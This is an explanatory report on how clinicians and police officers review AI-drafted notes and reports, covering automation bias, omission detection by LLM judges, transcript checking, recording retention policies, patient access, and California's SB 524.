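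*Augmentation or erosion?*, a review, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms. They had each image in front of them throughout, along with a suggested rating that they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was right, radiologists at every level of experience rated about 80% of the images correctly. When it was wrong, the figure fell to 19.8% for inexperienced radiologists and 45.5% for very experienced ones.

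Experience helped those radiologists because they knew what a mammogram should look like. It would also help a doctor notice an implausible dose, but 5 mg and 10 mg of amlodipine are both ordinary doses, and she cannot know from her training which one this patient takes.

People also defer to software more when its output is harder to verify, according to another review, *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*. If this holds for visit notes, doctors who review them from memory alone should be more prone to automation bias, because they have no recording to check when they doubt something. None of these experiments tested that.

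Reliable software can make reviewers less careful. Most of the drafts that Biro and colleagues used were sound, and they suspect that this made the physicians less attentive. After the exercise, 90% of the physicians called the drafts trustworthy and 75% called them safe, although all but one had just sent a patient a reply with an error. Fox and colleagues report that delegates at a workshop held by Britain's medicines regulator had a similar worry about scribes, that clinicians check less as a product proves reliable. Suppose a vendor halves the share of drafts with an error, from 30% to 15%, but doctors relax and their catch rate drops from 60% to 20%. The share of signed notes with an error stays at 12%.

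Checking also takes time that the scribe was supposed to save. *For the record*, a review of voice technology in health care, cites simulations in which clinicians needed an average of 4.5 minutes to edit each draft. At that pace, a doctor with 20 visits a day would spend an hour and a half editing. *A Conceptual Model for Ambient AI Adoption* lists lack of time and lack of training in fact-checking among the reasons clinicians miss errors.

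Clinicians admit they don't check everything. Stoiacovici, Tănase and colleagues (2026), in *Trusted but Not Fully Verified*, surveyed staff at a Romanian hospital early in 2026. The 56 who regularly used generative AI for documents, usually ChatGPT for letters and discharge summaries, said they checked an average of 70% of the output line by line. Nearly two-thirds had come across an error that could have affected a patient. Those who trusted the output more checked less of it (ρ = −0.31), though the survey can't show which came first. People probably overstate how much they check. Even if the 70% is accurate, someone who catches half of the errors in the texts she checks, and none in the rest, catches 35% of all the errors.

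Fox and colleagues suggest that clinicians read a few places closely:

- allergies and medications
- any examination the note describes
- the patient's identity, if the record doesn't fill it in
- the diagnosis the doctor gave aloud
- tests or prescriptions recorded as done

This is sensible for a doctor who has one minute instead of five, since the serious errors in their audit clustered in those places. They haven't tested whether it raises the catch rate, and a doctor who looks only there could miss the dizziness.

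### How many signed notes might still contain an error

The audit by Fox and colleagues and the experiment by Biro and colleagues allow a rough estimate of the errors that remain after review. If 31.3% of drafts contain an error, each faulty draft has just one, and doctors catch 25% to 35% of these errors, then between 20.3% and 23.5% of signed notes still contain an error (0.313 × 0.65 and 0.313 × 0.75). A doctor who signs 20 AI-drafted notes a day would sign four or five that contain an error.

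The two figures come from different tasks. One describes scribes' notes of mostly acted consultations, and the other describes physicians reading replies to patients' messages. The result is useful for showing which assumptions matter, but it is not a measured rate.

| Drafts with an error | Catch rate 25% | Catch rate 35% | Catch rate 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 31.3% (all errors in the strict audit) | 23.5% | 20.3% | 15.7% |
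| 24.8% (without invented identities and dates) | 18.6% | 16.1% | 12.4% |

The table may understate how well human review works. Doctors know their own patients and would surely notice some errors that a stranger wouldn't, such as a man described as a woman. *For the record* also cites much better results for human review of dictated notes.

But other assumptions make the table too optimistic. The 265 or so distinct errors in the audit fell in 177 notes, an average of 1.5 each, and a doctor is less likely to catch every error in a note that has several. A doctor who catches 30% of errors has only a 9% chance of catching both in a note with two. The strict audit may also have left out real errors, since the two clinicians who checked its work accepted all 13 of the rejected candidates they saw. And the calculation ignores correct passages that a doctor changes for the worse.

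Police reports and meeting minutes need separate figures. An officer who expects a defence lawyer to go through the report has a strong reason to read it carefully, while someone who receives the minutes of a routine meeting may not open them.

### The patient as a second reviewer

The patient was also in the room, can often read the note online, and knows some things better than the doctor does. She would probably notice a diagnosis of diabetes she doesn't have, or her husband's transplant recorded as her own, which one of the Irvine clinicians found in a draft. She is less likely to notice the wrong type of ovarian tumour, another of the errors in the Davis pilot.

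The patient may also remember things that the doctor has forgotten, as a second participant can when checking meeting notes. She could then correct an omission if she reads the note, notices what is missing and gets the clinic to add it.

Each of those steps loses some errors. Let r be the share of patients who read the note, p the chance that a reader notices a particular error, and c the chance that the clinic then corrects it. If the patient's catches are independent of the doctor's, the error survives both reviews with probability

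e(1 − d)(1 − rpc).

With e at 31.3%, d at 30%, and r, p and c all at an invented 50%, the share of notes with an error falls only from 21.9% to 19.2%. If the clinic asked every patient to read the note before leaving and corrected every error they pointed out, the share would fall to 11.0%, even if patients were no more observant than before. They would also be reading while the visit was still fresh.

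Doctors and patients probably don't catch errors independently, because a plausible error can fool both. Patients can misremember too, and may come to believe an exaggerated symptom after reading it, as in the symptom-rating study by Merckelbach and colleagues. When doctor and patient disagree, the clinic has to choose between their memories. The pharmacy's records may show whether the dose was 5 mg or 10 mg, but not whether the patient mentioned feeling dizzy.

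## What checking against a recording adds

Suppose the doctor in the blood-pressure visit can open the transcript beside the draft. To check "amlodipine 5 mg", she finds the passage about the drug and reads all of it. The patient says 5 mg, the daughter says 10 mg since March, and the patient agrees, so the doctor corrects the dose. She then looks for the lung examination and finds no mention of it. She may have listened to the chest in silence, but the missing mention prompts her to ask herself whether she did.

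She could check every sentence of the draft this way and still miss the dizziness, because the draft doesn't mention it. To find it, she has to start from the transcript, decide which of the patient's remarks belong in the note, and check that the draft includes each one. This takes much longer. The recordings that Anderson and colleagues used averaged about 13 minutes, so a doctor who replayed 20 of that length a day would spend more than four hours listening. Reading is faster, but she would still have to go through every conversation in full.

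### Links from the note to the transcript

Software can do some of the searching by linking each statement in an account to the passage it came from. Roberts, Bedrick and colleagues (2026), in *Retrieval, not hallucinations, will be the limiting factor*, call such links the generally accepted remedy for unsupported statements in clinical AI tools. They write mainly about tools that draw on a patient's existing records, but links to a visit transcript work the same way. The links help reviewers find fabrications, which no passage supports, and alterations, which differ from the linked passage.

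The reviewer still has to read carefully. A link from "amlodipine 5 mg" might lead to the patient's first answer of 5 mg, while the correction comes two lines later. If the software transcribed "fifteen" as "fifty", the link leads to the same mistake in the transcript, so the error looks confirmed until someone plays the audio.

Links don't help with omissions, because a missing statement has nothing to attach a link to. Roberts and colleagues say the only complete remedy is to read the whole record, which would cancel out the time the tool saves. All eight clinicians interviewed so far in a study by Roberts raised hallucinations as a concern, but none had thought seriously about missing information until the interviewer asked. Yet the review by Asgari and colleagues found an omission rate of 3.45%, more than twice the hallucination rate, according to *Knowledge Graph-Augmented Ambient AI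 for Clinical Note Generation* (2026).

### Dictated notes checked against the audio

Hospitals had people check machine-made text against recordings long before ambient scribes existed. A doctor dictated a note, speech recognition turned it into text, a professional transcriptionist corrected the text, and the doctor signed it. Zhou, Blackley and colleagues (2018), in *Analysis of Errors in Dictated Clinical Documents Assisted by Speech Recognition Software*, studied 217 such notes by 144 physicians at two American health systems. They compared all three versions of each note with their own careful transcription of the audio.

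| Version of the note | Total errors | Errors per 100 words | Notes with a clinically significant error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speech recognition | 8,161 | 7.4 | 63.6% |
| After the transcriptionist | 461 | 0.4 | 14.7% |
| After the physician signed | 328 | 0.3 | 7.8% |

The transcriptionists removed 94% of the errors, and the physicians then removed 29% of those that remained. The transcriptionists had the audio, since they marked parts of it they couldn't make out. Zhou and colleagues describe the physicians only as receiving the edited text, and don't say that they had the audio too.

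The audio may not explain all of the gap between 94% and 29%, because the physicians saw only the errors that the transcriptionists had missed, which were probably the harder ones. Many of the errors that the transcriptionists caught could be corrected without a recording, such as "cereal high resolution anoscopy" for "serial". The physicians also had about two errors per note to find, compared with 38 for the transcriptionists, and checking text wasn't their main job. Half of them took more than 23 hours to sign after the text came back. Sixteen signed notes still contained marks that transcriptionists had left for the physician to fill in, and in three of these the missing word was clinically significant. The physicians did better on clinically significant errors, cutting them from 41 to 21.

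A fair comparison would have given some physicians the unedited text with the audio and others the same text without it. The study does show that people with the audio, training and time can remove nearly all the errors from a text like this.

Transcriptionists also restored most missing words, reducing deletions from 2,829 to 174 by the study's counts, again a 94% drop. In dictation, every word belongs in the note, so someone following along notices at once when one is missing. A scribe's note is supposed to leave out most of the conversation, so the reviewer has to judge whether each missing remark matters. That judgement may be the main difficulty with omissions, and a reviewer who has a recording still has to make it.

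Some errors survived both reviews. One physician dictated oxycodone, an opioid, every four hours as needed for pain. The speech recognition software dropped "as needed", which left an ordinary prescription with a different meaning, and neither the transcriptionist nor the physician put the words back.

### AI judges that read the transcript

If doctors don't have time to read every transcript, software could read it for them. Developers often use an LLM judge, a language model that they ask to find errors in another model's text. In August 2026, Fox and colleagues tested whether such judges notice omissions when they have the full transcript.

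The investigators first needed notes with known errors. They couldn't use clinicians' notes from two public collections as the correct versions, because AI auditors found at least one material discrepancy with the transcript in each of the 98 notes they checked. The investigators therefore had AI models list the facts in each transcript and repair the notes to match. They then made a second copy of each note with one error in it. The main test used 293 copies with a fact removed, 202 with something added or altered, and 112 repaired notes without a planted error.

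The investigators tried eight designs, which combined three choices. The judge checked either only whether the transcript supported the note, or also whether the note was complete. It answered either yes or no, or gave a score from 0 to 10. The investigators asked it either once or eight times. All eight used the same GPT-family model with its reasoning switched off, to keep the cost and speed close to those of routine checks.

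The main measure, paired discrimination, is the probability that the judge rates the flawed copy below the repaired one, counting a tie as half:

P(flawed < repaired) + ½ P(tie).

A judge that guesses scores 0.5. The eight designs scored between 0.79 and 0.94 on added or altered content, but only between 0.50 and 0.63 on omissions.

In practice a judge sees one note and has no repaired copy to compare it with. The best scoring design flagged 8.3% of the notes with an omission and 6.5% of those without one, a difference small enough to be chance. A yes/no design flagged 42.3% of the notes with an omission, but also 32.1% of the others.

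Rewording the instructions helped only a little. The company's own judge was instructed not to count omissions as errors. Deleting that instruction didn't improve detection, but telling the judge to report clinically important omissions raised detection to 25.6%, with false alarms unchanged at 12.1%.

A better model or more computation helps detect omissions, but they remain harder to detect than added or altered content. Switching on reasoning for one design raised its score for omissions from 0.57 to 0.67, but also raised its score for added and altered content. With a Gemini-family model, the same design flagged 19.9% of the notes with omissions and 2.1% of the others, compared with 4.7% and 5.7% for the GPT-family model without reasoning. The Gemini-family model's paired scores were still 0.96 for added or altered content and 0.68 for omissions. Stronger models have appeared since, so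 these detection rates may already be out of date.

Fox and colleagues think the gap exists because the judge can check a wrong statement against the transcript, but an omission leaves no statement to check. A doctor who follows links from the note has the same problem.

### Listing the facts before reading the note

The remedy that worked was to give the judge a list of facts to look for. One model lists the facts in the transcript, about 39 per consultation, without seeing the note. A second stage removes duplicates and unsupported items and grades each fact's importance. The software then checks the note for each fact and flags the note if any critical fact is missing.

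Fox and colleagues also found a cheaper version by accident. An automatic search for better instructions had produced a prompt telling the judge to list the facts and then check them. The judge did poorly with this prompt until the researchers gave it enough room to reason, which let it follow the instruction.

| Method | Notes with an omission that it flagged | False alarms | Cost per note |
|---|---|---|---|
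| Best single overall score | 8.3% | 6.5% | – |
| Separate steps: list, grade, check | 24.6% | 2.7% | $0.45 |
| One prompt: list, then check | 36.9% | 6.2% | $0.046 |

The two methods did better on critical omissions, flagging 39.7% and 58.9% of them. The more expensive method identifies the missing fact, such as an allergy to an antibiotic, and quotes the transcript. The cheaper one returns only a score, so the reviewer still has to search for the omission.

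Having the list explains only part of the improvement. Paired discrimination rose from 0.57 to 0.63 when a judge received the list but still gave one overall score, and to 0.79 when it had to give a verdict on each fact. Averaging the verdicts loses much of this gain, because one missing fact among 38 hardly changes the average. A human reviewer could use the same method by listing the patient's main points from the transcript before opening the draft, then checking the draft for each one.

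Both methods almost always failed to catch an omission when the note mentioned the fact somewhere else. For example, a draft might leave the dizziness out of the patient's history but say under the plan to "review dizziness next month". The step-by-step method flagged none of 57 such notes, and the single prompt flagged four. These omissions can still matter, because the remaining mention was usually under a different heading, where a hurried reader might not look.

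Listing facts also does little to catch fabrications, because an invented lung examination doesn't remove anything from the list. The step-by-step method therefore needs a separate check for added content. The single prompt didn't have this weakness. Neither method uses the audio, so both would miss a dose that the speech recognition software got wrong.

False-alarm rates rose sharply on real scribe output. The investigators ran both methods on 261 notes from their earlier audit, 87 with a confirmed omission and 174 in which the audit had confirmed no error. The step-by-step method flagged 51.7% of the notes with a confirmed omission and 22.4% of the others. The single prompt flagged 85.1% and 44.2%, or 32.2% and 5.2% with a stricter cut-off.

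If 154 of every 1,000 notes contain an omission, as in the audit, the step-by-step method would correctly flag about 80 notes and wrongly flag about 190, based on its rates for real notes. A doctor who found nothing wrong in most of the flagged notes might soon stop opening them. But some of the 190 probably do have gaps, because the audit's strict panel rejected most suspected omissions.

### Showing the reviewer what the note left out

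Other tools show the reviewer passages of the source that may be missing from the account. *CARE* scores every sentence of the source for importance and for whether the summary covers it. On a set of medical conversations, it highlighted about 15 of the 52 sentences in an average transcript, and these contained 89% of the omissions that a stronger AI model had identified.

The same project tested the highlights with clinicians in 75 reviews. The share of omissions the clinicians found themselves rose from 50.4% to 60.3%, and to 79.0% when the researchers also counted what the tool had highlighted. Reviews took no longer. The sample is small, but the results suggest that reviewers who have the source find more omissions when software highlights where to look.

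The hard part is deciding which sentences matter. In *OmitEHR*, Lin, Welch and colleagues (2026) trained a model on 5,000 hospital admissions to predict which sentences in a patient's records the doctors had used in their own summaries. Their tool shows the reviewer the highest-ranked sentences that an AI summary doesn't cover. Two clinicians reviewed up to ten suggestions per summary for 25 admissions. On average, at least one of them confirmed 5.6 suggestions from this tool and 3.3 from a method that asked a language model to judge importance.

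Lin and colleagues worked with written records, not conversations. Their approach also treats doctors' past choices as the standard. Weiner and colleagues found that doctors' notes often left out social problems that patients had raised, so a model trained on such notes could learn to leave out those problems too.

### Deciding which passages to replay

All these tools rely on the transcript being right. Checking the transcript means listening to the audio, and a reviewer needs a way to choose which parts to replay. Karbalaie, Seoane and Abtahi (2026) tested one in *Cross-model disagreement as a reference-free signal for prioritizing human review*. They ran eight speech recognition systems on the same recordings, lined up the transcripts word by word, and counted how many systems agreed at each position. If five systems transcribe a word as "fifteen" and three as "fifty", the reviewer should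 replay that moment.

They used 50 clips of medical teaching videos, a little over eight hours in all, and one person corrected the transcripts by ear.

| Systems that agreed on the word | Share of all words | Share of these words that were wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 7 or 8 | 71.5% | 0.6% |
| 4 to 6 | 25.8% | 17.2% |
| 3 or fewer | 2.8% | 56.3% |

A reviewer who checked every word on which six or fewer systems agreed would check 28.6% of the words and find 93.7% of the errors. About four in five of those checks would find no error. Checking only the words in the last row would take far less time but find only about a quarter of the errors. All eight systems made the same mistake in 1.6% of the errors, so comparing the systems could not reveal those.

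Real visits would probably be harder. Each clip had a single speaker giving a prepared talk, whereas patients hesitate and relatives interrupt. With only one speaker, the test also couldn't cover wrong speaker labels, such as assigning a daughter's migraines to her mother. Reviewers would also have a lot to replay, since more than a quarter of the words were flagged. At the speed of these talks, a 13-minute visit would contain about 2,000 words, nearly 600 of them flagged.

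A scribe could shorten the list by flagging only the doubtful words that affect the note. In the test by Anderson and colleagues, only about a fifth of the potentially important transcript errors reached the note. If the systems disagree about the patient's street name, nobody needs to replay the recording, but if they disagree about the dose, the doctor should hear those few seconds before signing. Karbalaie and colleagues didn't test this because they worked only with transcripts.

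### What video adds to audio

Audio recordings miss some facts. In *Vision-Enabled AI scribes reduce omissions in clinical conversations*, Menz, Scarfo and colleagues (2026) measured how much a camera helps in a task that depends heavily on sight. Ten pharmacists wore smart glasses while they asked simulated patients about their medicines, with the packets in view. An AI scribe built on Google's Gemini model wrote up 100 of these interviews twice, once from the video with sound and once from the audio alone.

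The scribe recorded 98% of the 2,160 details correctly with video and 81% without it. Omissions fell from 358 to 10. Wrong entries fell from 52 to 36, which could be due to chance. Most of the improvement came from one item, the strength and form of each medicine, which the scribe got right 97% of the time with video and 28% without. People often name a drug without reading out the rest of the label. Video made no difference to how well the scribe recorded the reason for taking each medicine, which people usually mention but the label may not show.

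The scribe gave the reviewer still images of the packets as well as the transcript. The researchers could fill in all ten remaining omissions by looking at these images. Misread labels should be just as easy to correct from a clear image, but the researchers didn't measure how often a busy pharmacist would catch them.

The conditions favoured video because the labels were new, the lighting was good, every patient had the packets to hand, and the researchers had refined the scribe's instructions using video recordings. They also didn't test gestures or physical examinations. Glasses might capture the patient shaking her head, but only if the doctor was looking at her rather than at the screen. A packet can also mislead. If the woman in the blood-pressure visit had brought an old box of 5 mg tablets, the video would have supported the wrong dose.

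Doctors can also add some of the missing information to the audio by saying it aloud. KFF Health News describes a primary-care doctor, Dina Capalongo, who now says what she is examining and what she finds. When she listens to the artery in a patient's neck, for example, she may say that she doesn't hear a bruit, a sound that can indicate narrowing. This gives a later reviewer something to check without a camera. It would also make an invented examination easier to spot, because a doctor who always speaks her findings would expect to see them in the transcript.

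### How often reviewers open the source

A recording helps only if somebody opens it while it still exists. Roberts and colleagues mention "low verification rates" as a weakness of links but give no figure. The other studies in this section don't report how often clinicians open the source in ordinary work or how long it takes to check one statement. Transcriptionists returned the dictated notes after a median of about an hour, but that includes time in a queue.

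This missing figure matters as much as the catch rate. Let o be the share of statements for which the reviewer opens the source, and let s and m be the catch rates with the source and from memory alone. If reviewers choose the statements at random, opening the source prevents

e × o × (s − m)

errors per statement. In the earlier invented example, always opening the source prevented three wrong doses per hundred notes. A doctor who opened it for every tenth note would prevent only 0.3.

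Doctors are more likely to open the source when a line looks doubtful, which could make each check more useful. Checking would also stop some of them from "correcting" a dose that was right. But reading the draft can remove the doubt. To avoid relying on doubt, a scribe could play the few seconds of audio behind every dose and allergy before the doctor signs. Someone would still have to remember the dizziness, or one of the omission checks would have to find it.

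## Whether the recording is kept

All these checks need a recording or a transcript, and many hospitals delete theirs within weeks. Suppose the patient from the blood-pressure visit comes back after a month, as her doctor asked. She says that her dose was 10 mg all along, not the 5 mg in the note, and that she had mentioned feeling dizzy. Whether anyone can check depends on which software the clinic bought, how it was configured, and sometimes how quickly the doctor signed the note.

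### How long the audio and transcript last

No common standard governs whether recordings are kept. Misrai, Bruchon and colleagues (2026), in *Using ambient AI in clinical consultations*, credit Gerke and Simon with first documenting how differently vendors treat audio, transcripts and notes. The table compares the policies of UCLA Health (reported in The Star's *Your doctor is using AI to take notes. What could go wrong?*, 2026) and UCSF Health with NHS England's guidance, *Using AI-enabled ambient scribing products in health and care settings*. The other rows come from vendors: Nextvisit AI's *How Long Is Recorded Audio Stored?*, Jane's *AI Scribe*, Microsoft's *Dragon Copilot experience for nurses FAQs*, iScribeHealth and Commure.

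| Policy | When the audio disappears | Who can open it before then |
|---|---|---|
| Nextvisit AI, live transcription | The software never saves it | Nobody |
| Jane, default setting | When the software finishes the draft | Nobody at the clinic, though a backup copy survives for a week |
| NHS England | Once the professional has signed off the note | Patients can request a copy while it exists |
| UCLA Health | After 14 days | Usually not the patient |
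| UCSF Health | Within 30 days | Not the patient |
| iScribeHealth | After 30 days | Clinicians and approved staff |
| Microsoft, nurses' version | Within 90 days | No playback, and the transcript only during the current shift |
| Commure | After six years | Only authorised staff, if the user has deleted the session |

Penn Medicine tells patients that it keeps recordings for "a short time" but doesn't give a number. Most of the rules that mention transcripts treat them like the audio. According to Heidi's *What is Data Storage in Healthcare?*, each organisation can choose to keep its transcripts for anywhere from 1 to 90 days.

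Default settings matter because busy clinics may never change them. Jane's default deletes the audio before the doctor has read the draft, so the doctor can't replay the visit even when reviewing the note immediately. The clinic can choose a longer period, but an individual doctor can't. Athelas deletes no audio until the clinic sets a retention period in days. With Nextvisit AI, how long audio is kept depends on which mode the doctor used, and the ordinary recorder keeps it for 30 days.

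NHS England allows an organisation to delete the recording and transcript after a professional has approved the summary as accurate, unless it needs them to monitor the tool's safety. The guidance also tells clinicians to check every note soon enough for the review to be meaningful, but the software can register only that somebody approved the note. If a doctor signs a note without reading it, the organisation may then delete the only evidence that could show this.

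It remains uncertain how common early deletion is in American hospitals. Goodman and Morgan discussed the question in "Digital Exhaust or Digital Gold?" (*New England Journal of Medicine*, December 2025). According to *AI Medical Scribes*, a summary by the prostate-cancer support group IPCSG, Goodman and Morgan believe that most or perhaps all US institutions delete transcripts once the note is final, and that many never receive the audio from the vendor. They based this on conversations with colleagues and in research and legal networks, because hospitals hadn't been publishing their policies.

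### Recordings that exist but won't play

The retention period for data can be much longer than the time a reviewer has to use it. With its product for nurses, for example, Microsoft keeps audio, transcripts and drafts for up to 90 days to support and improve the service, but nurses can't play the audio. Only the nurse who made the recording can see the transcript, and only until the shift ends. Once she files the values in the patient's chart, she also loses the highlighting and the view of the source.

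If a colleague questions an entry the next morning, the nurse has to rely on memory, although Microsoft may hold the conversation for another three months. According to another answer on the same help page, Microsoft doesn't retain audio after processing, which conflicts with the 90-day retention period. The nurse can't replay the conversation in either case. These limits apply to the nurses' version, and the doctors' version may work differently.

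Microsoft keeps some data even longer for a different purpose. According to its *Frequently asked questions about Dragon Copilot*, it keeps dictated speech and its text for 180 days so that the software can adapt to each user's voice.

Other vendors design their products so that clinicians can check the notes. iScribeHealth lets clinicians open stored recordings throughout its 30-day retention period, and Abridge (2025) advertises a feature that links each summary to its source data. However, UC Davis Health tells patients in *Clinical Note-Taking Technology* that it deletes all Abridge recordings after 30 days, after which the links can no longer lead to the audio.

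### What a patient can obtain

A patient who disputes her note would want the recording too, but American hospitals generally refuse to hand it over. UCSF Health explains that the recording isn't part of the "designated record set", the records that US privacy law entitles patients to see. CPCMG, a paediatric group, adds that several people may be on the recording, transcripts contain errors, and copies create security risks.

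The AMA's *Patients don’t have right to ambient AI recordings, court says* reported in August 2026 that a Washington judge had supported this position, ruling against a right to exam-room audio in one of the first such decisions in the country. The judge regarded the audio as serving administrative purposes, much like a doctor's handwritten notes. Both do help the doctor write the record, but handwritten notes contain only what she chose to write down, while a recording also contains what she missed. Law360's *When AI Listens, Are Patients Entitled To The Recording?* describes a patient's fight for the recording of a telehealth visit as a possible sign of litigation to come.

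English patients have stronger formal rights. NHS England's guidance treats audio, transcripts and notes as personal data that a patient can request, and an organisation that receives a request must pause deletion. If a patient complains that the record is wrong, she can also ask the organisation to leave the data alone while it considers the complaint, and it must do so. But a patient normally sees the note only after the doctor has signed it, and by then the organisation may already have deleted the recording she would need to check it against.

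The patient could make her own recording. In The Star's article, Michael Turken, a UCSF physician, said patients can always ask to record, and that oncology patients commonly do. But UCSF Health's policy generally forbids private recordings, citing California law and staff privacy. A patient there who follows the policy cannot get the hospital's recording or make her own.

Even a complete recording establishes only what people said. If a doctor wrongly tells a patient that she has diabetes, an accurate recording will contain the false diagnosis. NHS England expects organisations that keep such a recording to mark the error so that nobody copies it into another record, but it doesn't expect them to edit the recording itself.

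### The case for deletion

A recording captures much that a doctor would deliberately leave out of the record. Patients make asides, relatives interrupt, and people mention their friends. Huang and colleagues point out that these third parties never consented. The concern is greater in psychotherapy, and The Markup's *Your medical provider might be recording your mental health care visits* (2026) reports worries among both patients and practitioners. Turken says that patients who don't feel comfortable saying everything should ask the doctor to turn the recording off. If a patient hides her drinking because she fears a permanent recording, the note will be wrong, and replaying the recording won't reveal the error.

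Deleting the recording also limits what a thief can steal. Insight Health, a scribe vendor, argues that a second copy of patient data adds risk but no value once the note is in the chart, and cites the American privacy rule that organisations should hold only the minimum necessary. Sharona Hoffman, a law professor quoted in The Star, thinks scribe data isn't necessarily more exposed than other medical data, but a breach still can't expose a deleted recording. Insight Health's claim that the second copy adds no value is weaker, because a recording duplicates the note only if the note is accurate and complete.

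Lawyers and insurers worry most about conflicting records. ProAssurance, which insures doctors against malpractice claims, warns that the other side in a lawsuit could demand a complete recording. Even a small mismatch between the audio and the note could then cast doubt on the whole record and suggest that the doctor hadn't reviewed it properly. The insurer therefore sees "scant justification" for keeping audio after the note is in the chart.

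This is a real risk for a careful doctor. In the audit by Fox and colleagues, the share of notes with an error rose steeply once minor or arguable points counted as errors, and an opposing lawyer would have good reason to count them. But deletion also protects careless doctors. In the blood-pressure visit, the patient would need to prove the mismatch over the dose. According to IPCSG's summary, Goodman and Morgan observe that hospitals keep transcripts long enough for editing but destroy them before a lawyer would usually file a claim.

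Deleting the recording can also hurt the doctor. If she warned the patient about a side effect and the note leaves it out, the recording would have supported her. Misrai and colleagues think a transcript could help a doctor whose spoken reasoning followed the guidelines, though not in every dispute. And patients who record their own visits will have evidence that the hospital can't check against a recording of its own.

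Alaap Shah, a lawyer at Epstein Becker Green, suggests handling each type of record separately. The chart would hold only what the clinician had reviewed, a retention policy would cover drafts, and technical logs would go in a governance file. This would keep the chart readable, but it doesn't settle how long to keep the recording.

### Lawsuits over the recording itself

Much of the 2026 litigation is about whether anyone should have recorded the conversation at all. Medical Daily's *AI Scribes Are Now Recording Millions of Doctor Visits* (2026) describes a suit against Sharp HealthCare that centers on patients' consent. *Wiretapping class action targets AI in the doctor’s office* (O’Brien, 2026) reports a claim that health-care providers' use of AI breaks Pennsylvania's wiretapping law. *Children’s hospital sued for allegedly sharing patient conversations to train AI model* (Van Alstin,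 2026) covers a suit accusing Dayton Children's Hospital of letting Abridge take recordings offsite to improve its products. The courts may reject these allegations.

Deleting a recording early wouldn't answer a claim that making it was unlawful. It would better address the Dayton complaint, but only if the vendor also deletes its copy. Goodman and Morgan object that hospitals destroy transcripts while vendors keep versions without names and use them to build products. UCSF Health says it uses recordings only to write notes, not for research or training. Where contracts allow such use, the vendor can study the scribe's errors but the hospital can't.

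### The case for keeping it

Goodman and Morgan argue for keeping recordings mainly because, without something to compare the notes with, nobody can judge a scribe's accuracy in real visits or learn whether clinicians catch its mistakes. In their invented example, a patient has back pain that feels "like fire across the side", hurts to touch and doesn't get worse with movement. The AI note lists only musculoskeletal back pain and a plan for physical therapy. The patient's words could instead suggest shingles without a rash, but a doctor who reads only the note at the next visit has no reason to think of it.

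The firm Dean Dorton, whose healthcare auditors have examined AI-transcribed encounters, warns that short retention periods can limit an organisation's ability to validate its notes.

Misrai and colleagues want hospitals to use transcripts to audit care as well as notes. An auditor could see whether a surgeon discussed the alternatives to an operation, which the note may not show. They present this as a proposal to test, and their own pilot is reported in an unreviewed preprint. They acknowledge that doctors who expect an audit may start speaking for the auditor's benefit. To reduce that risk, they would have an independent body run the audits and keep the results out of disciplinary proceedings.

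Which documents an organisation keeps determines what anyone can later learn about its reviewers.

| What the organisation keeps | What an investigator can find out |
|---|---|
| Approved account only | Whether it is plausible and consistent with itself |
| Approved account and AI draft | What the reviewer changed, but not whether the changes were right |
| Approved account and source | Which errors remain, but not whether the software or the reviewer made them |
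| All three | Errors in the draft, the share the reviewer caught, and correct passages the reviewer spoiled |

Only the last row gives the catch rate. An American hospital that deletes recordings as Goodman and Morgan describe falls in the first row, or in the second if the vendor still has the draft. Police forces have usually been in the third.

### Police footage and the missing draft

Body-camera footage is potential evidence, so the agency keeps it in its evidence system under a set retention schedule, whether or not the officer used AI to write the report. Defence lawyers can compare the final report with the video, but until recently they couldn't see Draft One's unedited text.

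In 2025 the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital-rights group, examined public records, company manuals and marketing material and found that Draft One kept neither its first draft nor any later version. When an officer pasted the text into another records system and closed the window, the draft disappeared. At a recorded round table, an Axon product manager said this was by design, because "the last thing we want to do is create more disclosure headaches" for police and prosecutors.

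The missing draft matters when a report contains something damaging. EFF gives the example of a suspect who says "yeah" throughout a conversation to show that he is listening. If the report treats one of these as a confession, the footage can show the mistake but not its source. The software may have misinterpreted the word and the officer missed the error, or the officer may have added the confession and can now blame the software.

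EFF also found that agencies struggled to identify which reports involved AI. Police in Lafayette, Indiana, told the group that they couldn't produce a list. The sheriff's office in Palm Beach County, Florida, found more than 3,000 such reports from about four months, but only because each one carried a disclosure that staff could search for. Axon tracked use internally and exported the data for one Colorado department that asked.

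Axon defended the design in a reply printed in *Cops’ favorite AI tool automatically deletes evidence of when AI was used*, saying that police have long saved only the final approved report, not the edits along the way. It added that a permanent audit trail shows whenever an officer uses Draft One, and that agencies could now export usage reports, which resolve the complaint about lists. The comparison with ordinary drafts is less convincing because, as EFF points out, an officer's own drafts all come from the officer. EFF argues that the software's version and the officer's version are two separate records.

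EFF opposes AI-written police reports altogether, so its conclusions are stronger than the little evidence it has about accuracy. Its central finding about the drafts doesn't depend on its views, because Axon said the same thing.

Axon has since added a setting that saves the original AI text before the officer edits it, according to its March 2026 guide. An earlier user guide lists no way to retrieve drafts. The setting is off by default and available only to law enforcement in the United States. An agency that turns it on can compare the first draft with the final report and the footage, but the software still doesn't save the edited versions in between.

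Draft One still doesn't store the details that officers add before it writes the draft. The log shows that an officer added something, but not what. If an officer dictates "he swung at me" and the software works this into its narrative, the statement will look like the software's in the saved draft.

An agency can also require officers to change between 10% and 40% of the words before submitting a report, and moving words around counts towards the total. A comparison of the first draft with the final report would then show plenty of editing even from officers who had corrected nothing.

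### California's SB 524

Axon says it built draft retention to support new legislation. California's SB 524, which the governor signed on 10 October 2025, is the clearest example. GovBuddy's *SB 524* (2025) reproduces the final text, which contains no special start date, so under California's usual rule it took effect on 1 January 2026. It applies to any official police report that AI wrote in full or in part, and has four main requirements:

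- The report must name the AI program and state that AI helped write it.
- The officer must sign to verify that the facts are true and correct.
- The agency must keep the first AI draft for as long as it keeps the report.
- The agency must keep an audit trail, for the same period, that identifies the officer who used AI and any footage behind the report.

The signature required by SB 524 sets a higher standard than Axon's default statement, in which the officer vouches only for his or her recollection. But SB 524 doesn't require officers to watch the footage before they sign, so an officer who has checked the report only against memory can still attest to the facts.

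The law also requires agencies to identify the footage but doesn't require them to keep it. If an agency routinely deletes video after two years but keeps the report for ten, the draft will remain after the footage is gone. An investigator could then see what the officer changed but couldn't check the footage to see whether the officer was right. Axon offers a setting that deletes saved drafts along with the footage. Turning it on in California could break the law, and Axon advises agencies that must keep reports longer than evidence to leave it off.

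SB 524 also provides that a draft isn't an officer's statement. This presumably makes it harder for a lawyer to present a deleted line as something the officer once claimed. That seems fair, since the officer may have deleted the line because it was false.

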